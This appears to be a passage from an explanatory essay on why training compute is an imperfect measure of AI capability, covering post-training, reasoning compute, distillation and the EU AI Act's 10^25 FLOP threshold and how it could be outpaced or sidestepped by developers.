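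Scaling laws still held. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, fitted benchmark scores to compute for eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 performed about as well as its compute predicted, or better. OpenAI had found another input that was cheaper to increase, the compute used for post-training. In this stage, which follows pretraining, developers refine a model's behaviour, partly with reinforcement learning. Until 2024 most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then researchers found ways to train models to reason, which made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

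Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 had cost $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, the new methods could have matched it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. A forecaster who looked only at total training cost would have seen it fall ninefold and expected a worse model.

This may be a one-off. Epoch AI estimates that developers could raise this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, and further increases would add heavily to the total. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again and GPT-6 to probably use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives it 166 on the capability index, the highest score at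 the time. But OpenAI has not published its training compute, so outsiders can't check the prediction.

GPT-5 also shows that the trend in compute depends on which compute people count. Its final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but its total development compute was probably larger because OpenAI ran more experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training its models or running them for customers. Total development compute might be the better stand-in for what AI can do, but only the company knows the figure.

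Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the capability index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Training compute does not include this run-time compute, though the two are partly interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut run-time compute about tenfold. A developer can therefore reach the same performance with a smaller training run if the model uses more compute per answer.

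A forecaster who tracks compute has to choose which kind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the compute used for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. The other figures in the table are from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

| Input | Growth in a year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | ×2.5 | ×16 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | ×3 | ×27 |
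| Anthropic's spending on compute | ×4 | ×64 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | ×4.6 | ×97 |
| Largest training runs | ×5 | ×125 |

These are all reasonable measures of the compute that goes into AI, but after three years the highest is eight times the lowest. Transistor counts never had this problem, because the transistors a factory makes are the same ones the customer's program runs on.

Distillation breaks the relation between compute and capability more completely. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of an older one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities for 3 per cent of the compute, or 103 per cent if the total includes BERT's own training. Both figures are correct, and the choice between them determines whether compute looks nearly irrelevant or decisive. Epoch AI also asks whether to count the larger model's compute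 when a small model learns from text the larger one has written.

### Laws that use compute as a stand-in

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing a systemic risk.

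The case for such a rule is that regulating by compute requires much less precision than forecasting by it. A regulator only has to separate the models that deserve attention from those that probably don't, which requires no doubling time or exact curve. A regulator can also apply the rule before a model exists, which is impossible with a benchmark score. The 10^25 FLOP threshold also spares small developers. Reaching it at the pace of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run would take about 8 million chip-hours, or $16 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, far beyond most universities and start-ups. Mertens and colleagues found compute to be most informative when the differences in it are enormous, which also supports such a rule.

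The case against a fixed compute threshold is that it stays the same while training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites efficiency gains of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. After three years at the slower rate, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 12 days on a thousand of the H100 chips that Meta used, at Meta's utilisation. At the faster rate it would take 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or about a day and a half on one chip. The faster rate comes from models that catch up with existing ones, often through distillation, so it is a poor guide to what a group could do alone, but regulators also have to worry about groups that can distil.

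*The Closing Window* concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that the approach would probably become infeasible if dangerous models could be trained on a single consumer chip. The largest runs have probably already passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. At the report's growth rate of fivefold a year, leading runs grow from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months. Regulators therefore have to raise the threshold to watch only the most advanced models, but lower it to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, so no single threshold can do both for long.

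Developers can also adapt to a compute threshold. One set between the compute of GPT-5 and that of GPT-4.5 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model, although OpenAI had commercial reasons for using less compute on GPT-5. A company could deliberately stay below a threshold by putting more effort into post-training, distilling a larger model, or letting a small model reason for longer, and it might lose very little performance.
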